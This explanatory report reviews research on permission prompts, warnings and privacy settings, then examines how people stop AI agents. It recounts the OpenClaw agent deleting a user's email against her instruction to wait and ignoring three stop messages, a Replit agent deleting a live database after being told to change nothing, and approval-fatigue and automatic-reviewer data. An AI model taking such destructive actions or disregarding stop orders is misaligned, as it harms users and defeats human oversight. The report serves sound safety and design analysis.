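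One product often combines permissions and settings. For example, an AI agent might ask for permission before it deletes a file and have a setting that turns these requests off.

### A list that most people passed over

In 2011, Android phones showed users a list of an app's permissions just before they installed it. Users could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. Android had 134 permissions, with labels such as "Read phone state and identity".

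*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people noticed and understood the list of app permissions. The researchers met 25 Android users in a coffee shop and asked them to install a coupons app on their own phones. The participants thought the study was about how people choose apps. After each participant had passed the permissions page, the researchers asked what had been on it.

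Of the 24 participants who had installed an app without help (one never had), four (17%) had looked at the permissions. Ten had not looked but knew that the page listed them, and the other ten did not know that permissions existed. Three people said they used to look but had stopped, perhaps because they had grown used to the warnings, which about 90% of apps showed.

The researchers also surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements in apps, and 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they downloaded an app. People can misremember or exaggerate, but the figure is close to what the researchers saw in the coffee shop.

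Each survey respondent also answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. Only eight of the 302 who completed the quiz got all three right. A correct answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones, though 53% of answers included at least one correct option. The coffee-shop participants were asked a simpler question, whether an app they used could send text messages without their knowledge. Only 9 of the 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing.

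Poor wording was part of the problem. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". Thirty people correctly said that it let an app place calls, but 27 thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card.

Only two of the 25 people in the coffee shop had paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and cancelled an installation because of them. Felt and colleagues suggested that a few such people might be enough to protect everyone else by warning them, and six participants had learned about permissions from reviews. Such warnings are useful against a malicious app with thousands of users, but less useful for a choice that depends on one person's circumstances, such as whether to share her location with a relative.

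### Asking at the moment of use

Android's designers originally listed an app's permissions at installation because they feared that people would start accepting every prompt if they saw too many. But at that stage users couldn't tell what the app would do with each permission. Since Android 6.0, released in 2015, apps have asked for sensitive permissions while running.

*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) describes how phones currently handle app permissions. Android asks the user for permission the first time an app tries to use a protected resource, such as the camera. iPhones do much the same, and add an "allow once" option for location. Apple also requires developers to write a reason for the request, which appears in the prompt, while Android doesn't require one.

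People are much less likely to miss a prompt that interrupts them than a list on an installation page, but they may still make a choice they don't want. According to *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026), earlier research found that people struggled to make informed decisions even when the prompt appeared in context, and that they later regretted many of the permissions they had granted. Their preferences also varied a lot with the situation. Someone who lets an app use her location to plan a route may not want it to have her location that night, but she has already granted the permission.

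An app's access can grow after the user grants a permission. Android sorts permissions into groups, and *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* examines how an app on Android 16 can gain further permissions within a group without asking the user again.

Asking for a permission in the middle of a task may make people more likely to agree. For *From Neglect to Resignation* (2026), Meng, Liu and colleagues interviewed 31 smartphone users in China in 2014 and followed up three times, the last in 2023, when 25 remained. At first, participants took a permission prompt to mean that the app needed the access to work. They grew more wary when they noticed advertisements that reflected their behaviour. By the end, many felt resigned, because they believed companies could infer so much from other data that refusing one permission made little difference. Interviews with such a small group can't show how common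 this is, but they suggest that inattention isn't the only reason people tap "allow".

People can understand information about permissions if they read it. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Google Play Store's Privacy Transparency Channels* (2025), 190 Americans looked at three sources of privacy information about an app, and all three improved their understanding. But the study directed them to the information. In *PrivacyAssist* (2026), which tested a tool that warns people about apps' privacy practices, only 19.2% of participants regularly checked app permissions.

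After trying the tool, 73.1% of participants said they would cancel an installation if it warned them. That figure probably overstates how many would actually cancel. In 2011, 57% of survey respondents claimed to have rejected an app because of its permissions, but only 20% of the people in the coffee shop could give details of a time they had done so.

### Browser warnings that people obeyed

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested whether people ignore every warning on a screen, as many security experts used to think. The study used records of more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed users during ordinary browsing. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the site anyway.

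| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals information (phishing) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the site's identity (an SSL warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People turned back at more than nine in ten of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and phishing. These warnings filled the whole page and were almost never wrong. SSL warnings were much less reliable. They often appeared because somebody had set up a harmless site incorrectly, so people who clicked through them may have had good reason to.

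Chrome users clicked through SSL warnings more than twice as often as Firefox users. Firefox's warning had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title, and it took three clicks to dismiss, while Chrome's took one. The extra clicks probably weren't the main reason for the difference, because 84% of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks also made the third. Chrome's malware warning also took more clicks to dismiss than Firefox's malware warning, but it stopped fewer people.

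Some of the gap came from which warnings Chrome's figures included, rather than how the warnings looked. Chrome did not let users click through warnings on certain important sites, such as PayPal, so its figures left out the warnings that might have worried people most. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

Firefox also remembered when a user had accepted a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. If a user turned back from one site but visited another nine times despite its warning, she would have clicked through one of two warnings (50%) in Firefox but nine of ten (90%) in Chrome.

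The study therefore can't show how much a better-looking warning would help, and both browsers have changed their warnings since 2013. But it is strong evidence that people will obey a warning if it interrupts them, is usually right and makes turning back the easy choice.

### Settings that people have to look for

Chen, Zha and colleagues (2019), in *Demystifying hidden privacy settings in mobile apps*, measured how often apps hide their privacy settings. A setting counts as hidden only if people have trouble finding or understanding it, so the researchers started with two studies of nearly 1,000 users. Participants looked for settings in hundreds of apps and rated nearly half of the settings difficult to find.

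The researchers then identified 14 features typical of hidden settings and trained a program called Hound to detect them. Hound was right 93.5% of the time on settings the researchers had already labelled. They ran it on 100,000 apps, and it classified 36.3% of the privacy settings as hidden. Of those, 82.2% exposed the user's data by default, so about 30% of all the privacy settings were both hard to find and set to the less private option.

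Most of the hidden settings were in an unexpected category or had a confusing description. Apps added more privacy options over time, but some settings that had been easy to find became harder to find.

Websites have similar problems. *It's a scavenger hunt* (Habib, Pearman and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which 24 people each tried two tasks on a set of nine sites, such as stopping marketing emails or deleting their personal data. Participants received a hint if they ran out of ideas or were still stuck after eight minutes. Almost everyone needed help to find at least one of these options.

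The researchers counted every action, including clicks, scrolls and ticked boxes. The table compares the average number of actions participants took with the minimum needed.

| Where the choice was | Fewest actions needed | Actions participants took |
|---|---|---|
| Account settings | 9 | 26.1 |
| A link in the privacy policy | 22.3 | 37.5 |
| Written instructions in the privacy policy | 9.3 | 57.6 |

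Following the written instructions in a privacy policy should have taken few actions, but people took about six times as many. On another site, the option to stop marketing emails was in the account settings under "privacy" and "contact details", but some participants looked under "alert preferences" instead. Nearly all participants given this task found the option easy to use, but most found it hard to locate.

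The researchers told participants what to look for, so the study measured how easily people could find the controls more than whether they would discover them unprompted. The participants were also probably more careful about privacy than most people, since all 24 had at some time cleared their cookies or browsing history.

More recent work suggests that users still overlook privacy settings. In *Navigating Social Media Privacy*, Charnsethikul, Zunquti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 541 users of Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn, TikTok and Snapchat. They showed participants screenshots of common privacy settings, asked which ones they had seen before, and then had them look for some of these in the app. Eighty per cent had never seen at least one of the settings, and 79 per cent found at least one hard to locate.

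Those totals sound worse than they are, because each person answered questions about several settings and was counted if they struggled with even one. The results for individual settings on Instagram are more informative.

| Instagram setting | Taps needed | Had never seen it | Found it hard to locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the account's posts | 3 | 10% | 7% |
| Who can send messages | 4 | 16% | 8% |
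| Whether others can see that the user is online | 4 | 43% | 64% |
| Personalised advertisements | 5 | 54% | 77% |

The settings for messages and online status were both four taps away, in the menu "Messages and story replies". People evidently looked there for the message setting, but few would think to look there for the online status setting. A company that only reduces the number of taps may therefore leave a control hard to find.

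Participants aged 45 or over had seen fewer settings and took longer to find them. TikTok users had less trouble than users of the other apps, so some of the difficulty must come from how companies arrange their menus.

### An encryption tool that people had but could not use

Most people don't care much about coupon apps or marketing emails, and they might do better with a task that mattered to them. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) tried to give people a good reason to succeed. Their 12 participants each played the coordinator of a political campaign, who had to sign and encrypt the candidate's secret itinerary with a program called PGP 5.0 and email it to five colleagues.

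A PGP user has a public key, which others use to encrypt messages to her, and a private key, which she uses to decrypt them. Each participant therefore had to get the colleagues' public keys and use them to encrypt the itinerary. All 12 were experienced email users, but none could explain this kind of encryption beforehand. They had 90 minutes and the manuals. The researchers posed as the colleagues and emailed participants when something went wrong.

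Only four participants sent the team a correctly encrypted message, and two of those needed fairly explicit hints. Seven encrypted the message with their own public keys, so the team could not read it. Three sent the message unencrypted. Two of them realised their mistake at once, but the third seemed to think that PGP had encrypted it automatically.

These people knew they needed encryption, had the program in front of them and could consult a 132-page manual. They failed mostly because they didn't understand how to operate the program. The man who wrongly thought he had encrypted his message was worse off than someone who knew he had failed, because he had no reason to stop sending secrets.

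PGP 5.0 is long obsolete, and 12 people is a small sample, but more than 15 years later, researchers who tested a newer PGP tool on pairs of volunteers still judged it unusable for most people. Another email encryption tool, however, scored very well for usability in a user study, and people made no more mistakes encrypting messages by hand than when the tool did it for them. Messaging services such as WhatsApp now encrypt messages by default, so their users don't need to know that keys exist.

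### Defaults that people did not choose

Default settings can protect or expose users who never change them. In the 2025 survey by Charnsethikul and colleagues, 92% of participants wanted at least one setting to be more private than its default. On Instagram, 64% wanted more privacy than the default for personalised advertisements, which was also the setting that most people found hard to locate.

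Many people don't realise they have anything to change. In *Misalignments and Demographic Differences in Expected and Actual Privacy Settings on Facebook*, Lowens, Scarnecchia and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension and a survey to compare 195 Facebook users' actual settings with what the users thought they were. Every participant was wrong about at least one setting, according to Charnsethikul and colleagues, and most thought their settings were stricter than they were. People who believe they are already protected are unlikely to look for a setting.

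Companies may have little incentive to fix this. Charnsethikul's co-author Jelena Mirkovic said that the social media industry "benefits when users share more on their platforms", as quoted in *Click Here for Confusion*, an article by Julia Cohen for Charnsethikul's institute. The researchers recommended making "friends only" the default and letting people who want more exposure change it.

One reasonable objection is that saying in a survey that you want more privacy has no downside, but a more private account may be harder for old friends to find. People also want different things from different services. LinkedIn's users were often happy for strangers to see their profiles because they were looking for work. Whitten and Tygar pointed out that software can encrypt a connection automatically but can't determine which files a person wants to share.

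However, making an account too public is the more serious mistake. A user who notices that her account is too private can open it up, but if it was too public, she can't know who has already seen or copied what was there, even after she closes it. When no default suits everybody, this is a good reason to choose the one whose mistakes people can undo.

### From a calm search to an emergency

No participants in these studies were in danger, and most had plenty of time. The researchers measured whether calm people notice, find and understand a control, but did not test how people perform under stress.

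Some of the results may be too pessimistic for an emergency. A woman who has just learned that a violent former partner is tracking her phone will read a permission screen more carefully than someone who wants coupons. Laboratory studies can also make people look more careless than they are. In one study of browser warnings that Akhawe and Felt reviewed, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through the warnings, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

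But a user can be highly motivated and still not know where a setting is. Habib's participants needed help even though they were searching on purpose, and fear would probably have narrowed their search. The studies of how people find and operate controls are therefore a better guide to emergencies than the studies of whether people notice a list they have no reason to read.

Even controls that people consider easy to find can take too long. Instagram users took an average of 101 seconds to find the setting for who can see their posts, including the time spent reading and answering the question. The setting was three taps away, and only 7% of users found it hard to locate. If the search took half of the 101 seconds, it would still last more than twice as long as the Silent Solution message.

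Speed matters less for many privacy settings, because the harm builds up over months and people have to change the setting before they notice anything wrong. A study of calm people therefore tests roughly the right conditions for those settings. Such a study is much weaker evidence about a control that someone must use within seconds, such as the stop button for an AI agent that has started deleting the wrong files.

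## Stopping an AI agent that is already acting

Summer Yue is a director of alignment at Meta, where her job is to get AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she tried to use her phone to stop an AI agent that was deleting email from her personal inbox. She sent three messages telling it to stop, but it carried on.

The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It can run commands, handle email and use other services for its owner. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that its first code dated from 25 November 2025 and that 600 people had contributed to it within three months.

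### Three minutes at the inbox

Yue had first tried OpenClaw on a "toy" inbox with nothing important in it. This worked well for weeks, with the agent suggesting which messages to archive or delete and Yue deciding. She then gave it her real inbox with a similar instruction, to make suggestions but "don't action until I tell you to".

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. The conversation and every email the agent reads take up space in that window. When it fills up, the software condenses the older material, a step called compaction, and continues from there. Yue's real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and she concluded that this was how the agent lost her instruction to wait while keeping the job of sorting the inbox.

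Another post by Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshots. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what was going on and whether it could describe what it was doing. The chat was filling with the commands the agent was running, and the model had added comments to some of them. In one comment, which began "Nuclear option", the model proposed to trash everything from before 15 February that was not on a list to keep.

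At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", and at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything". The agent kept deleting, with comments about getting "ALL remaining old stuff" and looping until everything old was gone. At 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". That did not work either, so she ran to the Mac mini, the small desktop computer running the agent, and shut down its processes.

Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction not to act. Landymore reports in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* that the reply began "Yes, I remember. And I violated it". The reply is poor evidence of whether compaction had removed the instruction, because her question had just repeated it, and a language model can give a confident account of its earlier behaviour without any record of it.

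Accounts also differ on how much email she lost. The agent replied that it had trashed or archived hundreds of messages. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them, while *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so "irreversibly" may be too strong. The screenshots do not support reports that the agent wiped the entire inbox, since its commands targeted older email and excluded the messages on the list.

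### The six words that worked

OpenClaw already let users stop the agent by text message. The software ended the agent's current run if a message matched one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. The command "/stop" worked too. The word list appears in a mirrored copy of *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the OpenClaw code change that replaced it.

The software trimmed spaces from the ends of the message, changed capitals to lower case and then compared the whole message with the list, so "STOP" matched but "STOP OPENCLAW" did not. None of Yue's three messages matched, so the software would have handled them like any other chat message.

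The project changed the list within days. The table applies the old and new rules to some messages that a worried user might send.

| Message | Original list | Release 2026.2.24 |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | Stops | Stops |
| Stop! | No match | Stops |
| Do not do that | No match | Stops |
| Stop don't do anything | No match | Stops |
| STOP OPENCLAW | No match | Stops |
| Stop deleting my email | No match | No match |

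The code change expanded the list from 6 entries to 20 and made the software ignore punctuation at the end of a message. Two of the new entries were Yue's own words, "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything". At that point, the project's automated tests still required the software not to treat "do not do that" as a stop command. The released version accepted that phrase too and added stop words in nine other languages, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026).

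The original list was deliberately narrow. An older test, which the change evidently removed, checked that "stop please" did not stop the agent. The developers sensibly kept the rule that a phrase must be the whole message. Software that stopped whenever a message contained the word "stop" would also react to "don't stop until you've finished" and "find a hotel near the bus stop", and a false stop can leave a job half done. Toyota had a similar reason for making drivers hold down the engine button in a moving car, and in both cases users could not see the rule.

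The two mistakes aren't equally harmful, though. Suppose the user needs two minutes to restart the task after a false stop, but eight hours to recover email after a missed one. A looser rule is then worth having unless it causes more than 240 false stops for every real emergency it catches. The calculation would be different for an agent in the middle of a bank transfer, where an interruption could itself do damage.

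A longer list helps, but no list can cover every wording people use. In 1987 George Furnas and colleagues reported that two people naming the same thing chose the same word less than 20% of the time. People probably agree more about "stop" than about most commands, but they add other words to it. Under OpenClaw's original rule, any extra word or exclamation mark made the message fail, so users who became more emphatic were less likely to stop the agent.

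The list of stop phrases also keeps changing. OpenClaw's current help page, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, includes "halt", which the earlier lists did not, and no longer includes "wait". A user who learned the phrases in February could be wrong about them by the end of the year. The page also covers how to "stop/cancel a running task" but does not list "cancel" as one of the phrases.

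### Telling the model and stopping the software

An AI agent works in a loop. The model reads the conversation so far and writes a command. The surrounding software runs the command and gives the result to the model, which writes the next command. The loop continues until the model treats the task as finished.

A user can try to end the loop by sending the model a message, but the model then has to read the message, understand it and stop. Engineers call this an in-band stop because the message travels in the same channel as everything else the model reads. In an out-of-band stop, the surrounding software breaks the loop, so stopping doesn't depend on how the model responds.

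An in-band stop can fail because the message has to wait until a long command finishes, because the model weighs it against the original task and carries on, or because compaction later removes it. According to Wang and colleagues, limits that users set in advance have the same weakness, because a prohibition typed into a prompt is a request that the model can consider and still violate. Yue's order to wait for her approval was in-band, and the wording of her three attempts to stop the agent made them in-band too.

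When an ordinary message arrives while the agent is working, OpenClaw now passes it to the model at the next break between steps by default, according to its help page. Users can instead have messages held until the run ends, then delivered one at a time or combined. They can also choose "interrupt", which ends the current run whenever a new message arrives and starts again from that message. With that setting, a message would stop the run however it was worded. But this is another control that users have to know about and switch on before anything goes wrong.

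It isn't clear which of these applied to Yue's agent. The software may have held her messages, so that the model didn't receive them while it was deleting her email. Her screenshots are consistent with this, since her question at 6:00 also seems to have gone unanswered. But they are equally consistent with the model reading her messages and continuing to delete.

In a chat app, users type both kinds of stop into the same box. "Stop" on its own goes to the software and "stop deleting my email" goes to the model, but the box doesn't show users which kind they have sent. In Gaver's terms, the box offers something close to a false affordance, because it suggests that any clear order will be binding. When "/stop" works, OpenClaw replies and includes the number of helper agents it has also stopped, but if a phrase narrowly misses the list, the user gets no error message prompting another try.

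OpenClaw's browser interface has a Stop button, which clearly shows users how to stop the agent without any special wording, but Yue was using a chat app. On phones, the button appears in the same place as the Send button, with only the colour and icon changed. A proposed fix listed in the Openclaw Newsletter describes people tapping it by accident while typing their next message.

Shutting down the processes on the Mac mini was also an out-of-band stop, and the most dependable one Yue had, because it didn't rely on the model, the list of phrases or the chat app. But she had to know which processes to end, and she had to be near the machine or able to control it remotely.

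### Would "stop" have been enough?

Readers told Yue afterwards that a plain "stop" would have halted OpenClaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. They were probably right, because "stop" was on the list of words that should end a run. But this is an inference from the code, not the result of a test, and it assumes that Yue's copy of OpenClaw used that list and could check her message while a command was still running.

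Ending the run may also leave background processes going. These are commands that the agent has started and left to run by themselves. The help page gives separate advice for ending them: the user has to ask the agent to run a "kill" instruction that includes the process's session ID. This implies that a stop phrase does not always end background processes, though the page doesn't state it.

This advice still relies on an in-band stop. The user has to know that a background process exists, find its ID and rely on the model to carry out her request, perhaps moments after it failed to follow an earlier one. If one of the commands the agent ran on Yue's inbox was a script that repeated until all the old email was gone, a stop phrase might have ended the agent's run while the script kept deleting email. The screenshots mention looping, but they do not show whether the loop was inside a single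 command or was the agent's plan for its next few steps.

### Whose failure it was

When a programmer asked Yue whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails or had made a rookie mistake, she replied "Rookie mistake tbh". In posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she explained that she had become overconfident after weeks of success with the toy inbox.

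Her critics had a point, because she gave new software the power to delete email that mattered to her. She also typed her instruction to wait into the chat, where compaction could remove it, instead of saving it in OpenClaw's memory file, whose contents survive compaction. The agent added the rule to that file afterwards.

On the other hand, she was using the product for its advertised purpose. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, pointed out that the first sentence on OpenClaw's website begins "Clears your inbox". Her careless set-up explains why she had to stop the agent, but it does not excuse the stop's failure to respond, since people need a stop largely because they make such mistakes.

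The lost instruction may explain why the agent began deleting, but not why it continued after Yue gave it three new orders. The compaction had already happened by then, so it could not have removed those orders. The deleting may also have begun for another reason. Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's configuration files, and she wondered whether she had missed one.

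A model that can write commands to sort an inbox can surely understand "Stop don't do anything." If it received the user's message and went on deleting, it failed badly, and a longer list of stop phrases would not fix that. If the message was waiting in a queue, the fault was in the software around the model. In both cases, she needed a way to stop the agent that did not depend on the model's response.

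OpenClaw had a stop control, but the list of words that triggered it was hidden from Yue when it was needed. The developers later extended the list so that the software would catch "emergency stop messages" more reliably, which supports this explanation. The stop words were already in the documentation, so Yue was in much the same position as a Tesla driver whose manual shows the door release.

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenClaw, because someone who has never read its documentation could easily guess the word "stop", whereas few people would guess that a car has a second door handle. Many users would have typed "stop" first and never learned that there was a list. Yue happened to use longer phrases, and she saw no indication that shorter ones would work better.

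Yue's job made the story famous. Ahmed asked what hope there was for the rest of us if a director at Meta was having difficulty, and Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, made a similar point at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. But research on alignment doesn't teach anyone OpenClaw's stop words, and an ordinary user who had read the help page the day before would have been better prepared than Yue was. Crawford also called for audits that trace what an agent did and who was responsible, and criticised "accountability laundering", in which a company blames its algorithm. The case for audits is strong, because without one nobody can tell whether Yue's messages ever reached the model.

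### Documented stops in 30 agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used agents, such as ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio, and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four agents had no documented stop even though they carry out tasks autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. The other six fell into neither group.

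On some business platforms, an administrator could only stop every agent at once or withdraw an agent from service altogether. An administrator who suspects one agent is misbehaving may hesitate to halt all the others, and that delay could matter more than the time it takes to find the stop button. Staufer and colleagues also found that users of five of the 30 agents, including the browser agent Perplexity Comet, could not easily step in or redirect a task before it finished.

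The researchers used public information available by the end of 2025 and did not test the agents. They asked the companies to correct any errors, but only four companies gave substantive comments. The four agents without a documented stop may therefore have one that was never described publicly, and any of the 30 agents may have changed since.

The figure of 20 is also a poor measure of protection, because it counts stops that appear in documentation or similar material, whether or not users know about them, can find them in a hurry or can rely on them. OpenClaw was not in the Index, but its documentation listed its stop words before Yue needed them, so it would have counted as an agent with a stop. A company could likewise meet a legal duty to provide a stop by documenting one that does little to help users.

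People also have to notice that something is wrong before they look for a way to stop the agent. Ten of the 30 agents provided a detailed record of their actions, while 12 provided no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. Yue could see OpenClaw's commands appearing in the chat. According to the current help page, most of these messages appear only if the user has turned on a more detailed display, and the page explains how to turn that display off. A user without it might have learned about the deletions only when she next opened her email.

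Even people who build agents can have trouble finding out how to stop one. In December 2025 a user of ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to automate office work, asked on its forum how to cancel agents that were still running during a test. The thread, *How Do You Abort/Stop a Running AI Agent* (2025), contains three answers. The first was to open another browser tab and enter an address that cancels the user's own transactions, but the user replied that there were none to cancel. The second was to look for background jobs with names such as "Update AIA agent messages" and end them. The third, posted more than 13 hours after the question, was to use the Cancel option behind the "more options" icon on the unwanted workflow's card.

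ServiceNow's agent is in the Index and is not one of the four without a documented stop. The person asking in the thread, a developer running tests, was sure that a stop must exist but could not find it. The Cancel option, if it applied to these runs, was a click or two away, behind an icon that does not suggest stopping anything. Because these were tests, nobody was in danger, and a single thread can't show how common the problem is.

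Even when a user finds and presses the right control, some of the agent's actions may continue. *Stopping the agent when it is paused at a terminal command*, a thread about the coding tool Cursor, describes an example, and one reply calls the fault a "known issue".

### Failures of control in 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues collected public reports of things going wrong between people and AI agents. They began with 3,754 records in two databases of AI incidents, searched for those involving agents, removed duplicates and checked the rest against news reports. That left 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They sorted these into 12 types of failure, and an incident could belong to more than one.

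They also divided the incidents by autonomy. In 453, a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions, as in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot. In the other 242, the agent took the lead and acted on its own between the points where a person was involved. Three of the types concern stopping an agent.

| Type of failure | Low autonomy (of 453) | High autonomy (of 242) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
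| Insufficient control: users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) | 81 |
| No timely intervention: the failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it before it takes effect | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) | 60 |
| Intervention or handoff failure: an attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person does not restore control | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) | 42 |

Yue's case appears as an example of a failed intervention. The 81 cases of insufficient control include a man in Germany whose Amazon Alexa began playing loud music at 2 am while he was out. He could not stop it from his phone, and the noise ended when the police entered his flat and unplugged it. Like Yue, he had an out-of-band stop that worked, but he was not home to unplug the device.

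The category is much broader than missing stop buttons. It also includes a case in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's live database after he had told it to change nothing, and another in which the design company Figma switched off a feature because it kept producing copies of Apple's weather app. The study's count of 81 therefore does not mean that 81 people were unable to locate a stop. Incident reports rarely contain enough detail to show whether a stop did not exist or the user had never heard of it, could not find it or worded it wrongly.

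The figures also don't measure how often agents get out of control. Incidents reach these databases because somebody made them public, usually in the news, and reporters favour dramatic failures, consumer products and stories in English. If a user types "stop" and regains control of her agent, the incident is unlikely to be reported. Wang and colleagues therefore did not treat their counts as rates or draw conclusions from differences between them.

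Their search also missed some cases. They checked a random sample of 280 records the search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the two databases would hold about 230 more. All 23 fit the existing types, so the list of types is more reliable than the counts.

The difference in the table between 1% and 22% for failures with no time to intervene may be partly real, since an agent that acts alone can finish before anyone looks. But most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so the comparison is also between older and newer products, and journalists may have been more interested in the newer ones.

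Wang and colleagues' examples are more useful than their totals because they show how little time a user may have. A Cursor agent working for PocketOS deleted the company's live database and all the backups stored with it in about nine seconds. Yue had at least three minutes and an open chat window. At PocketOS, even someone who was already watching and knew the right word might not have finished typing it in time.

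## Approval prompts, undo functions and safety settings in AI agents

An AI agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds. Users of agents that can work this fast need a control that takes effect before the agent acts, such as an approval prompt, or one that repairs the damage afterwards, such as an undo function.

Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are widely used agents that write and run software on the user's computer. Both companies have published figures on how people respond to the agents' approval prompts.

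### Before, during and after an action

An approval prompt makes the agent wait until the user allows or refuses an action, so it relies on the user's attention. A sandbox works even when the user isn't paying attention, because the computer's operating system stops the agent's commands from reaching the internet or files outside the sandbox.

By default, Codex works freely inside the project folder but asks before editing files elsewhere or using the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Anthropic's documentation describes several permission modes for Claude Code. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the actions in the user's place. In plan mode, Claude proposes a plan and waits for approval before editing anything. The bypassPermissions mode removes nearly all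 the prompts.

The table shows which controls appear on the screen and which the user has to know about. Many people run these agents in a terminal, a window where they type commands instead of clicking buttons.

| Stage | Control | How the user learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Approval prompt | It appears by itself |
| Before | Claude Code's permission mode | The status bar shows the current mode, and Shift+Tab changes it |
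| Before | Codex's permissions | The user picks from a selector on the screen, or types /permissions in a terminal |
| During | List of background work | The user types /tasks in Claude Code or /ps in Codex |
| After | List of changed files | The user types /diff |
| After | Restoring an earlier state in Claude Code | The user types /rewind or presses Esc twice |
| After | Restoring an earlier state in Codex | The user needs a copy saved beforehand |

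Users see the approval prompt even if they have never opened the documentation. Most later controls, such as undo, require the user to know a command, and people tend to need them when something has already gone wrong.

A user trying to leave plan mode can approve Claude's plan by mistake. Shift+Tab normally leaves the mode, but if Claude has just presented its plan and is waiting for an answer, Shift+Tab approves the plan and Claude starts editing. A user who wants to back out has to press Esc first.

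### What an undo function leaves out

Claude Code saves a checkpoint of the user's files before each new prompt, and /rewind can restore the files to any of the last 100 checkpoints. Checkpoints last about 30 days by default. Anthropic warns that /rewind covers only the changes Claude makes with its own editing tools. If Claude deletes or moves a file by running a command, /rewind won't bring the file back. It also can't reverse most edits by subagents, the helper agents that Claude starts for part of a task.

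This limit matters more in the acceptEdits permission mode, which lets Claude edit files and run several common commands in the project folder without asking. One of those commands deletes files. A user might reasonably choose acceptEdits because she knows she can rewind, but Claude could then delete a file without a prompt, and /rewind could not restore it. The approval rule and the limit on undo are on separate pages of the documentation, so she could read either page carefully and miss the problem.

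GitHub's coding agent, Copilot CLI, also takes a snapshot at each prompt, which users can restore with /undo. Codex used to have an /undo command too, and it was still listed in *Slash Commands* (2025), a copy of Codex's documentation dated 17 December 2025. OpenAI then disabled the command in a code change called *chore: un-ship undo* and deleted the tip about it in another, *chore: drop undo from the docs*. OpenAI now advises people to use version control, software that keeps a history of their files, and to save their work there often.

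Version control is more dependable than a built-in undo such as /rewind, but the user must have started using it before the accident, because it can only restore versions that were already saved. Someone who first learns about /rewind a minute after a bad edit can still benefit from it.

An undo function can also cause damage. A reply in *Critical Data Loss Bug*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged a fault that made undo delete files instead of reverting them. In *Bug Report*, a user of Google's Antigravity described a Restore button that removed files the agent had worked on in later turns. These two reports don't show how common such faults are, but they are a good reason to copy the current files before trying to restore the old ones.

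### Approval fatigue

When people approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention, developers call it approval fatigue. It resembles alarm fatigue in nurses.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and a later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they evidently do object when the question seems worth their time.

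A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. Most commands an agent proposes are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer examines every request it receives and approves about 99%. Finding out whether users are paying attention requires showing them a dangerous request and seeing what they do.

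Anthropic tested approval prompts with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The automatic reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

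Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain the difference, but the testers who got through that many prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The approval prompt failed about 86% of the times it was needed, compared with 11% for the automatic reviewer. Process engineers call this rate the probability of failure on demand. Using both would have added little protection over the reviewer alone, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands the reviewer missed.

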